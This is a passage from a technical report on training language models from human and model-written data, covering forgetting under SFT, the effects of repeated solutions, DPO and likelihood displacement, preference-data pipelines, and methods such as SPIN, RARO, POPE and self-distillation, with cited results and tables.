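### Own samples can go stale

Chen and colleagues also trained models by SFT on their own correct responses, sampled once before training began. The results suggest that forgetting depends on more than who wrote the responses. When the new task was instruction following, the smallest Llama model lost 6.9 points on other tasks with its own samples and 26.2 with the 70-billion-parameter model's responses. But when the new task was MMLU, it lost 34.6 points with its own samples and 28.9 with the larger model's. The smallest Qwen model lost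 14.0 and 11.9 points in the same comparison. After RL on MMLU, both models lost half a point or less.

Sampling new responses at the start of each pass over the prompts removed most of the forgetting, and accuracy on the new task was at least as high as with SFT on the larger model's responses. This fits Thinking Machines' explanation that Qwen3-32B got worse when trained on its own responses because a fixed set of samples becomes off-policy as the model changes.

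These results also complicate the claim that divergence predicts forgetting. On MMLU, training the smallest Qwen model on the larger model's responses moved it about three times as far from its starting point as training it on its own samples, yet caused slightly less forgetting. Across all runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. That figure may understate the relationship, because it pools tasks with very different scales. Training on Countdown produced divergences many times larger than training on MMLU, but not much more forgetting. Within a single task, RL always had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. Divergence seems to separate RL from SFT well but is less reliable for comparing one SFT dataset with another.

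Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *One Byte, One Token*, a paper on converting Qwen3.8-27B from multi-character tokens to single bytes. In pilot experiments for that project, they tried to train models to think less before answering. Training for about three passes on the model's own current correct outputs left accuracy unchanged at 49%, while four recipes that used data written by others lowered it by 5 to 14 points, regardless of the content's quality. Even outputs from one training stage earlier no longer counted as current.

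The paper doesn't break down the results by recipe, and a recipe that cut thinking more would probably lose more accuracy regardless of who wrote the data. The pilots are therefore suggestive, but they can't isolate the effect of authorship. In another comparison, training the model to predict the parts of conversations written by others made its predictions 26% worse on code and 16% worse on English. The damage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained it only on its own replies.

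Human-written Wikipedia articles made up 54% of the text used to train the final byte model, and the model's own outputs supplied the dialogue. When it answered without thinking first, it scored within three points of the original on mathematics, code and MMLU-Pro, but lost between four and six points on a Chinese exam and on instruction following. This shows that a model can train on a large amount of human writing and keep most of its abilities, at least when its own current responses supply the examples of how to answer. The Wikipedia text may still have done some harm, since there was no version trained without it for comparison.

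### Repeating the same solutions

A person usually writes one solution per problem, and developers make up for the small number by training on each solution several times. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, found that this repetition can do damage that only appears later. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, for the same number of steps each. He trained one copy on 579 solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 different solutions, about once each. He trained a third on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a new solution each time.

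All three then went through further training unrelated to mathematics. The ordinary stage was one pass over 8,544 examples from No Robots, a set of human-written instructions and responses. The two harsh stages were shorter but used three times the learning rate. One reused some of the No Robots examples, and the other rewarded bare answers to programming puzzles. The table gives accuracy on 221 test problems.

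| Solutions in the mathematics training | Before further training | After ordinary stage | After harsh instructions | After bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Own, seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Own, new at each visit | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, repeated | 95.0% | – | 33.7% | 1.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, seen once | 96.3% | – | 94.6% | 94.8% |
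| gpt-oss-120b, new at each visit | 96.0% | – | 95.4% | 95.4% |

The copies trained on repeated texts looked just as good as the others until the further training began. The third copy had no more problems to learn from than the first, so the damage came from repeating the same texts, not from the small number of problems. The effect went in the same direction whether the model or gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model, had written the solutions, but its size is much less certain. In repeated experiments with the harsh instructions, the extra loss from repetition ranged from about 13 to 61 points. Three passes instead of eight did little harm to this model, but already harmed two others in one of the harsh stages.

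The further training hid the ability more than it destroyed it. Five updates on new mathematics solutions, 160 examples in all, recovered almost everything the repeated copy had lost from training on the harsh instructions. Twenty updates on responses that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked just as well. Some of the forgetting in other experiments may also be ability that is hidden rather than lost. After SFT on Countdown, Chen and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B won none of its comparisons with GPT-4 on ordinary conversation, down from 41.6%. A fall to zero looks more like a change in how the model responds than a loss of its ability to hold a conversation.

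Sheikh measured accuracy by starting the model's reasoning for it. Measured this way, the untrained base model's accuracy fell only 0.2 points after the ordinary stage, which suggests that 8,544 human-written examples needn't do much harm to an ability the model already has. But after the harsh instructions, none of the copies he checked still started reasoning on its own, and each solved about a third of the problems or fewer. The human-written responses had changed what the models did by default, even in copies that kept their underlying ability.

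Sheikh didn't train on repeated human solutions, but training on them would be particularly exposed to this problem. A model can produce a new correct solution for every pass at little cost, whereas paying people to write eight solutions to each problem is expensive. Mixing a few of the original solutions into later training is a cheaper precaution. When they made up 6.25% of each batch in a gentler later stage, the model trained on repeated solutions kept its accuracy. This only helps if whoever does the later training has the original solutions, and someone adapting a released model often won't.

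## Demonstrations compared with preferences

Asking people which of two responses is better costs much less than paying them to write new ones. The model can write both responses, so the training data doesn't have to include any of the person's wording. Each judgement gives the developer far less information than a demonstration, but it can include information that a demonstration doesn't.

### What each signal contains

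A demonstration specifies every token of one good response. A comparison of two responses, like a verifier's yes-or-no verdict, supplies at most one bit. Ranking more responses supplies more information. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so ranking them supplies about 4.6 bits if all the orders are equally likely.

A comparison is often about something the model does. Suppose a model writes "At least she had a long life" in a third of its consoling letters. A person writing a demonstration would leave that sentence out, but SFT on their letter directly lowers the sentence's probability only at points that their text reaches, and they may never write the kind of paragraph in which the model usually puts it. If they compare two of the model's letters, one with the sentence and one without, their choice bears directly on the habit. However, a single choice doesn't show which difference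 between the letters mattered, so the developer needs many comparisons. A choice between two letters also can't supply something that neither contains, such as the name of the hospice.

### From a judgement to a loss

To train on comparisons, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

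$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%. The model assumes that everyone's preferences fit on one scale. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this assumption isn't reasonable for judgements pooled from many people, which can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.

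*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, which needs neither a reward model nor RL. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, it starts from the formula for the best result of RL with a drift penalty, the reweighted base model $q^*$ from earlier in this report. Solving that formula for the reward gives $\beta \log(q^*/p_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one subtracts their scores. Writing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model, $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the other, the loss is

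$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose a model answers the train question with "16:15" 20% of the time and "Quarter past four" 10% of the time, and a labeler prefers the second. The table shows two possible results of training on that pair with $\beta = 0.1$.

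| | Before training | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quarter past four" (preferred) | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| "16:15" | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
| All other answers | 70% | 70% | 94.8% |
| Difference inside $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.139 | 0.391 |
| Loss in bits | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Result A is what the labeler would expect. Result B has a lower loss, even though the preferred answer is half as likely as before and nearly all the lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared, most of which may be wrong. This is possible because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. With SFT on "Quarter past four", the loss would fall only if that answer became more likely.

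### When the preferred response becomes less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced outcomes like result B, which they call likelihood displacement, using a single prompt and one-word responses. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

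This wouldn't happen if training could adjust each word's logit separately, because the DPO gradient would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged. But a language model computes all its logits from one shared internal state. In a simplified picture, the words lie on a line, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2, and each word's logit is its position times the state. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to increase the state. An increase of 1 changes the logits by −3, −2 and +2, so "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both.

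Razin and colleagues' analysis has the same structure in many dimensions, and implies that the preferred response is more likely to lose probability when the two responses have similar internal representations. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also links the problem to similar responses and finds it on test data as well as training data. The loss isn't always harmful, since the probability may go to another wording of the same answer. But when Razin and colleagues used preferences to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an SFT term for the preferred response helped, but removing the pairs whose responses had the most similar representations worked better.

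### From written summaries to sampled ones

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published an early comparison of demonstrations and preferences in 2020. Their demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They fine-tuned models on these summaries, had labelers compare pairs of summaries from various sources, and used the judgements to train a reward model for RL. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit users' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only had SFT. The preference-trained model therefore did better than the people it had first learned from, but they were writing casually and were easier to beat than professionals would have been.

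For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. From worst to best, they rated GPT-3, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, the version trained on demonstrations, and the version that also had RL. In both projects, RL started from a model that had already been through SFT, so these results show what comparisons add to demonstrations but don't show which is better alone.

Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 came closer to comparing people's writing with the model's own. After SFT on 27,540 examples, Meta's researchers inspected 180 responses and found that the model's samples were often as good as those the annotators had written. So they moved most of the annotation effort to comparisons and collected more than a million. They also argued that annotators' writing varies a lot, that SFT teaches the model the worst of it along with the best, and that a model trained this way can't write better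 than the most skilled annotators. People agree more about which of two responses is better, they argued, and can appreciate work they couldn't have produced.

In recent reports on open models, people do even less of the writing. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) summarises the preference stage of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Large models answer 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scores the answers, and the best one is paired with a lower-scoring one. Nobody writes or judges a response at this stage, though the earlier SFT stage included some human-written responses. OLMo 2's preference data came from nearly the same process. For R1, in January 2025, DeepSeek began with a few thousand long solutions, including outputs of an earlier RL-trained model that annotators had cleaned up. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, Moonshot reports that models wrote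 candidate responses, which other models or people then judged and filtered. In these recipes, people mostly select and correct responses, and human demonstrations are a small part of early training. Closed developers publish much less about their data and may do something different.

### Why judging can teach what writing cannot

Suppose a volunteer's consoling letter is better than 90% of the letters a model writes. If the model writes 16, the chance that at least one is better than the volunteer's is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. If the volunteer can pick out the best one, which takes 15 comparisons in a knockout tournament, the developer usually ends up with a better letter than the volunteer's. If the volunteer can't tell good letters from very good ones, the developer gains little.

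This explains why people's judgements can contain information that their demonstrations lack, but not why a developer who already has the comparisons should train a reward model and run RL instead of using DPO. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and that sampling from the language model adds no new human judgements. They also prove that both methods produce the same language model if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the optimum.

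The routes gave different results in practice when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO throughout so that the training algorithm couldn't explain the difference. The offline version learned directly from the human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post, and paired the ones it ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when both versions had fewer comparisons to learn from.

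Their explanation is that a good judge is often simpler than a good writer, and a neural network can learn simple things from less data. They give the example of a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without going through a wall, but producing one requires knowing which way to go at every point. The reward model learns the simple rule from the comparisons, and RL then finds the behaviour that satisfies it. A reward model much smaller than the summariser picked summaries about as well as one the summariser's size, which supports this explanation.

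If this is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they had models write two-word summaries, and online training improved on offline training by only about one point. They then returned to normal summaries but ranked them with ROUGE-L, which scores how much of a summary's wording appears, in the same order, in a human-written reference. A judge would have to know the reference for each post, and a model that knew it could write it out. With this ranking, online training gave no improvement.

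Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out other causes. Two-word summaries also leave the model less room to produce a sample much better than its usual one, so a reward model has fewer such samples to select. Still, the ROUGE-L case resembles a question about someone's birthday, because anyone who can reliably judge the answer can also write it. This suggests that comparisons have the most advantage over demonstrations for behaviour and some skills, and the least for facts.

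### Whether the pairs have to come from the model

Swamy and colleagues' online version uses the model's own current responses, unlike the offline one, and they cite several studies from 2024 that also found an advantage for online training. One reason may be that DPO compares the model with its starting point only on the two responses in each pair. In the train example, the loss did not penalize the other answers' rise from 70% to 94.8%. RL with a drift penalty samples from the model as it trains, so a change like that would show up in the samples and be penalized. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for this reason, methods like DPO need preference data that covers more of the possible responses.

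But that can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained when both versions used DPO with the same penalty. Swamy and colleagues also sampled all the pairs from the model after SFT and had GPT-4o label them. Offline DPO then did about as well as a first round of online DPO. This suggests that much of the usual gap comes from training on responses from other sources, which a developer can avoid by collecting judgements on the model's own samples. Meta similarly collected new comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, using recent versions of the model. In the Swamy experiment, a further online round starting from the offline model still helped, as judged by GPT-4o, so samples from the improved model were useful even without new labels.

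On-policy pairs therefore help but aren't necessary. Geng and colleagues got large improvements from pairs in which other models had written both responses.

### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Geng and colleagues found that a model can learn from a preference pair even when both responses are worse than its own. They took a public preference dataset and removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. SFT on the remaining preferred responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same responses, paired with even weaker ones, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

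A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. Geng and colleagues took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response, and trained it on responses with fewer headings.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
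| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model toward three headings, whereas DPO taught it that more headings were better. After DPO, the model turned almost every word into a heading, although no response in the data had anything like 81 headings. The comparisons didn't show it how many headings were enough, as a demonstration would have.

The idea was then applied to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training. The preferred responses came from a small model and the rejected ones from an even smaller model in the same family, so nobody had to judge the responses individually.

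| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average of the preferred model | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own data | – | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the one built with much larger models and GPT-4o. "Weak" refers to a model's average over eleven benchmarks, though, and Qwen 2.5 3B solved 63.1% of the MATH problems, compared with 31.2% for Tülu before preference training. Tülu's rise to 42.6% on MATH could therefore come partly from imitating a model that was better at math. The Llama pairs avoid this problem on GSM8K, where Tülu rose from 76.0% to 81.5% even though the model whose responses were preferred scored 75.7%.

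Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. They treat a classifier as a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on its alignment with the correct direction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a student has an alignment of 0.8 and two teachers have 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating either teacher would lower the student's alignment. Moving the student toward the better teacher and away from the worse one adds a component of $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ in the correct direction, plus the difference between the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, those errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's own, so the student improves if training stops early enough. Real models often learn from similar text and may share mistakes, which could make this less reliable.

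A difference in quality between paired responses wasn't always enough to improve the model. When Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses and its 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the others, training made Tülu worse. Tülu became less likely to produce either response, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid two kinds of good answer. This matters for human-written responses because they could also be too far above a small model in some respects, though models wrote the responses in all the benchmark experiments. Geng and colleagues suggest having people lightly edit weak responses, which would create pairs cheaply, but they haven't tested this.

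### Demonstrations as one side of a comparison

A developer who has only demonstrations can still make comparisons from them, by treating each demonstration as better than the model's own response to the same prompt. Chen, Deng and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to every prompt, and the next model trains on the pair with a loss like DPO's:

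$$\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y$ is the demonstration, $\lambda$ plays the part of $\beta$ and $\ell$ is a decreasing function such as $-\log \sigma$.

The model's own responses may contribute less here than they seem to. Swamy and colleagues prove that if $\ell$ is linear and the samples come from the current model, the expected update equals the SFT update. By the zero-gradient identity, lowering the probability of the model's own unselected samples has no effect on average. Anything SPIN adds to SFT must therefore come from the curvature of $\ell$, which gives more weight to pairs the model hasn't yet learned to separate, or from the samples being slightly out of date.

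A model stops learning from SPIN once its responses are indistinguishable from the demonstrations. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, note that if $y'$ and $y$ are the same text, the loss is the same for every model, so training can become unstable. If the texts differ but come from the same distribution, the average loss is lowest when the model stays as it is, because $\ell$ is convex, though chance differences in a finite dataset can still change the model. In either case, SPIN gives the model no way to become better than the people or models that wrote the demonstrations.

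Wang and colleagues' alternative, T-SPIN, also keeps a response from the model as it was before the first round, and trains the model to prefer its recent responses to that original one. This gives the model something to learn even when its responses have become hard to tell from the demonstrations, but the method assumes, without checking, that the recent responses are better. Wang and colleagues also drop the comparison with $\pi_t$, because they found that models trained with SPIN often gave the demonstrations a lower probability than their own samples.

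SPIN and T-SPIN were both tested on 50,000 prompts and responses from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with ChatGPT. Before this training, Zephyr-7B averaged 38.6 on ten benchmarks. SPIN peaked at 41.1 in its third round and then declined, while T-SPIN reached 43.5 after five rounds. SFT scored 40.7 on the same 50,000 responses and 42.0 on all 200,000. Nearly nine tenths of T-SPIN's improvement came from GSM8K and the instruction-following test IFEval, where the model had initially scored only 2.8%. The results are therefore mostly evidence about eliciting abilities, and none of the target responses were written by humans.

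DITTO (Shaikh et al., 2024) uses the same idea to learn one person's style from fewer than ten of their own texts, such as emails or blog posts. It treats the person's texts as better than the model's responses, and responses from later in training as better than earlier ones. Its win rates averaged 19 percentage points higher than those of SFT, prompting with examples and other self-play methods. So few demonstrations give SFT little data, but the model can produce any number of responses that don't sound like the person, and each provides another comparison for training.

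### Training a critic on demonstrations

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use demonstrations to train a judge. Their method, RARO, has one language model play two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it sees both that answer and the expert's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for choosing the expert's answer, and the policy gets one when the critic chooses the policy's answer. Both get a partial reward for a tie. The critic also trains on old answers, because otherwise the policy could keep returning to tricks that the critic no longer detects.

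Unlike SFT, this lets the model find its own reasoning instead of copying the expert's text. That is useful when a demonstration contains only the result. The table compares RARO with other ways of training on the same expert answers. "Repeated DPO" means three rounds of training the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own, much as in SPIN.

| | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
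|---|---|---|---|
| Source of expert answers | GPT-5 | Reference answers | Published poems |
| Measure | Accuracy | Accuracy | Wins against the expert poem |
| Untrained | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Repeated DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RL with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On Countdown, the model learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack, steps that finished solutions don't show. It also improved when it could reason at greater length, while the SFT model didn't. Repeated DPO did no better than SFT on any of these tasks, so pairing demonstrations with the model's own answers wasn't enough by itself.

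For DeepMath, the title *Escaping the Verifier* slightly overstates the method's independence from a verifier. If the policy's answer matches the reference, the critic can't tell them apart, so its best choice is a tie, which rewards the policy. The reference therefore serves much like an answer key, although the critic still has to work out which answer is right when they differ.

Poetry is the only one of these tasks with human-written demonstrations, and it has no answer key. The rise from 5.9% to 25.0% is large, and it came from the same poems that SFT used. But GPT-5 was the judge, and its judgments may differ from those of human readers. Training was also less stable than on the other tasks, and the rewards of both roles fluctuated. On Countdown, Cai and colleagues found that RARO needed more training than RL with a verifier. Another limit is that the critic is rewarded for identifying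 the expert's answer, whether or not that answer is better. If the model began to write better poems than the published ones, the critic could learn to recognise the model's poems by their quality and score them lower.

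## Using the human response as a guide instead of a target

RARO uses a published poem to judge the model's poems, so the model never has to reproduce it. A developer can also put a human response in the model's prompt during training, so that the model can use its content while writing in its own words.

Suppose the developer shows a model the person's answer about the train and asks it for a solution. The person wrote: "Quarter past four. Twenty minutes takes you to three o'clock, and then there are 75 left." The model might write "14:40 + 20 min = 15:00, and 15:00 + 75 min = 16:15," which keeps the person's method but not the phrasing. In the earlier 400-bit example, about 20 bits specified a correct response that used this method, and the other 380 specified the wording. Ideally, the model would learn only the 20 bits.

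The methods differ in what the model sees, who writes the text it trains on, and what training rewards.

| Method | What the model sees | Who writes the training text | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The question | The person | The person's exact tokens |
| Finishing a started solution | The question, half the time with the opening of a human solution | The model | A correct final answer |
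| Self-distillation | The question; a teacher copy also sees the human response | The model | Agreement with the teacher's predictions |
| Gold-conditioned distillation | The question; a teacher copy also sees the human response | The person | Agreement with the teacher's predictions |
| Rephrasing | The question, plus the human response when rewriting it | The model | A correct final answer |

Most of the experiments again used responses from stronger models, though none of these methods depends on who wrote the response.

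### Starting from the opening of a solution

When a model never solves a problem, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, give it the beginning of a correct solution so that RL has something to reward. They collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. People had written some of the solutions and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written others. The method has four steps:

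1. Cut each solution at evenly spaced points, and find the shortest opening from which the untrained model reaches the right answer at least once.
2. If no opening works, choose a random one that is less than a quarter of the solution.
3. Put the opening in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
4. Run RL on an equal mixture of problems with and without their openings, and reward only correct final answers.

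The opening is part of the prompt, so the loss never directly raises the probability of its tokens. The table shows how the trained models performed without an opening.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% | 77.29% |
| RL | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% | 81.43% |
| POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% | 82.61% |
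| SFT on full solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 33.89% | 64.12% |
| SFT on the opening and the model's own successful ending | 5.14% | 24.50% | 38.12% | 77.62% |

The models had trained on these same hard problems, so only the AIME scores measure how well they do on new ones. With a single attempt at each problem, POPE solves about one more of AIME's 30 problems than plain RL does.

Plain RL did much better than one might expect on problems that the untrained model had failed 128 times each. Those failures only showed that the model's chance of success was low, not zero, and it did solve some of the problems when the researchers sampled again. For many of these problems, POPE only shortened the search, although Qu and colleagues write that it solves problems that remain unsolvable with standard RL. The gain of nearly ten points with 16 attempts is better evidence that the openings helped, though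 longer RL might have found some of those solutions too.

SFT on the full solutions did badly and made the model worse on AIME. One reason may be the quality of the solutions. Qu and colleagues print one human solution as an example, for a problem about the smallest set of distinct numbers in which each is a sum of $k$ others. The solution asserts that $k+4$ numbers are enough and that fewer are not, but it neither gives a set that works nor proves that a smaller one can't. A model that imitates this learns to state conclusions without an argument.

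The comparison also favours RL. Qu and colleagues introduce the SFT versions as SFT followed by RL, but the scores seem to be for SFT alone, in which case those models were never trained with a verifier. This seems to matter, because the model in the last row was trained mostly on its own text and still did worse than plain RL. The difference between RL with and without the openings is therefore better evidence about the value of a guide than the much larger difference between POPE and SFT.

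The openings helped most when the training set also contained easier problems. With 1,000 of these added, plain RL solved 2.24% of the hard problems on one attempt, compared with 13.98% for POPE. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to ray interference, in which RL improves the model fastest on problems where it already earns rewards, which holds back progress on the others. After training on this mix, the two methods were practically equal on AIME (61.9% and 62.0% on one attempt). On HMMT, a harder competition, POPE raised the share solved in 16 attempts from 60.1% to 70.4%.

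### Why practice with the opening carries over

Qu and colleagues use the term stitching for their explanation of why practice with a given opening helps a model that later has to find the opening itself. Partway through a problem, there are points from which the model could learn to finish. Without help, it rarely reaches one, and when it does, it usually fails to finish, so RL has little chance to reinforce the steps that led there. With the opening in its prompt, the model starts from such a point and learns through RL to finish. After that, an unguided attempt that reaches a similar point has a good chance of earning a reward, and RL can then reinforce the steps that led there.

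The model still has to reach that point. Qu and colleagues think it helps that reasoning models often recheck earlier steps or start again, even when the prompt supplied those steps. Guided attempts therefore also pass through positions near the start of the problem, which unguided attempts can reach.

They tested this by changing the instruction to tell the model to begin directly with the next step, without repeating, paraphrasing or referring to the opening. If the practice carries over because the model goes back over the opening, this change should weaken the effect, and it did. With the new instruction, the model did better when it had the opening but solved fewer problems without it.

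They also compared solutions to one inequality problem. The supplied opening used a sequence in which each term is a fixed multiple of the previous one. Without the opening, the model trained with the original instruction used similar extreme cases, but not that sequence. The model trained with the new instruction took a different approach.

A simpler explanation also fits the result. When a model restates the opening, the restatement is part of its own response, so training makes those words more likely too if the final answer is correct. With the original instruction, POPE may therefore train the model to write a paraphrase of the opening. The new instruction prevents both paraphrasing and backtracking, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

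### Learning from a copy that has seen the demonstration

POPE needs a verifier, so it wouldn't work for consoling letters. Self-distillation needs only the demonstration. Shenfeld and colleagues call their version self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. Each training step works as follows:

1. A student copy of the model answers the question without seeing the demonstration.
2. A teacher copy gets the question and the demonstration, with an instruction to answer in its own way.
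3. The teacher doesn't write anything. It reads the student's answer and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token.
4. The update moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's at each of those points.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's.

For a question $x$ and a demonstration $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

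This is the reverse divergence, though Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with the forward divergence at each token.

Suppose the student writes "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 16:" and gives "05" a probability of 90% and "15" a probability of 10%. The teacher, which has the human response "Quarter past four" in its prompt, might give "15" a probability of 95%. The update then makes the student more likely to write "15" there, even though the person never wrote that sentence. If the teacher also answers in digits, the update doesn't train the student to open with "Quarter".

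Shenfeld and colleagues show that this is equivalent to RL with the reward

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

which measures how much more likely the demonstration makes a response. If it raises the probability of "16:15" from one in a thousand to one half, the reward for "16:15" is about nine bits. The reward has an awkward side effect, because a demonstration also makes phrases such as "Based on the text" more likely. Trained students sometimes used these phrases even though they had no text in front of them. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

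As with other training on a model's own samples, the new information has to come from somewhere else. If a model's predictions were perfectly consistent, they would satisfy

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, c).$$

Demonstrations sampled from the model's own predictions would then leave its responses unchanged on average, much as in the zero-gradient identity. The model learns something new only if a demonstration differs from its predictions and the model can use the difference.

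The reward is good only if the teacher does well on the task and stays close to the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a task about choosing the right software tool. The model solved 42% of the problems without demonstrations and all of them with demonstrations, partly because each demonstration contained the correct call. But the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's responses and found valid reasoning in every one. The teacher diverged from the original model by about 1.0 bits, compared with 1.8 bits for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

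### What self-distillation taught

The main experiments trained the same model on three skills. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry demonstrations, and the paper doesn't state who wrote the others. In the table, the first number is accuracy on the new task and the second is the average on six older benchmarks.

| Training | Chemistry questions | Tool use | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
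| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT taught the model more than SFT did and caused far less forgetting. When one model was trained on all three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills with SDFT but lost much of them with SFT. SDFT's advantage also held with up to 128 attempts per problem, so it did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Training on responses the teacher had written in advance worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than having the teacher respond to the student's own attempts, so the teacher accounts for only part of the gains.

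Human-written answers usually leave out most of the reasoning, and another experiment tested how training on answers without written-out reasoning affects Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering. SFT on medical answers of this kind reduced its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SDFT on the same answers raised its accuracy to 43.7%, with an average response of 4,180 tokens. The teacher could still predict a long solution when given a short answer, so the student didn't have to match the answer's length.

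To test how well the models learned new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about them. The SFT model got every detail right on 80% of the test questions, and the SDFT model on 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 80% and 98%.

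But SFT trained on the questions and answers alone, while the SDFT teacher also had the article in its prompt. SDFT's score on the direct questions fell to 75% when the teacher had the article but not the answer, and was lower still when it had the answer but not the article. So SFT did better when both methods had only the answers, and SDFT's advantage on facts seems to depend on the article.

### Keeping the person's words but softening the target

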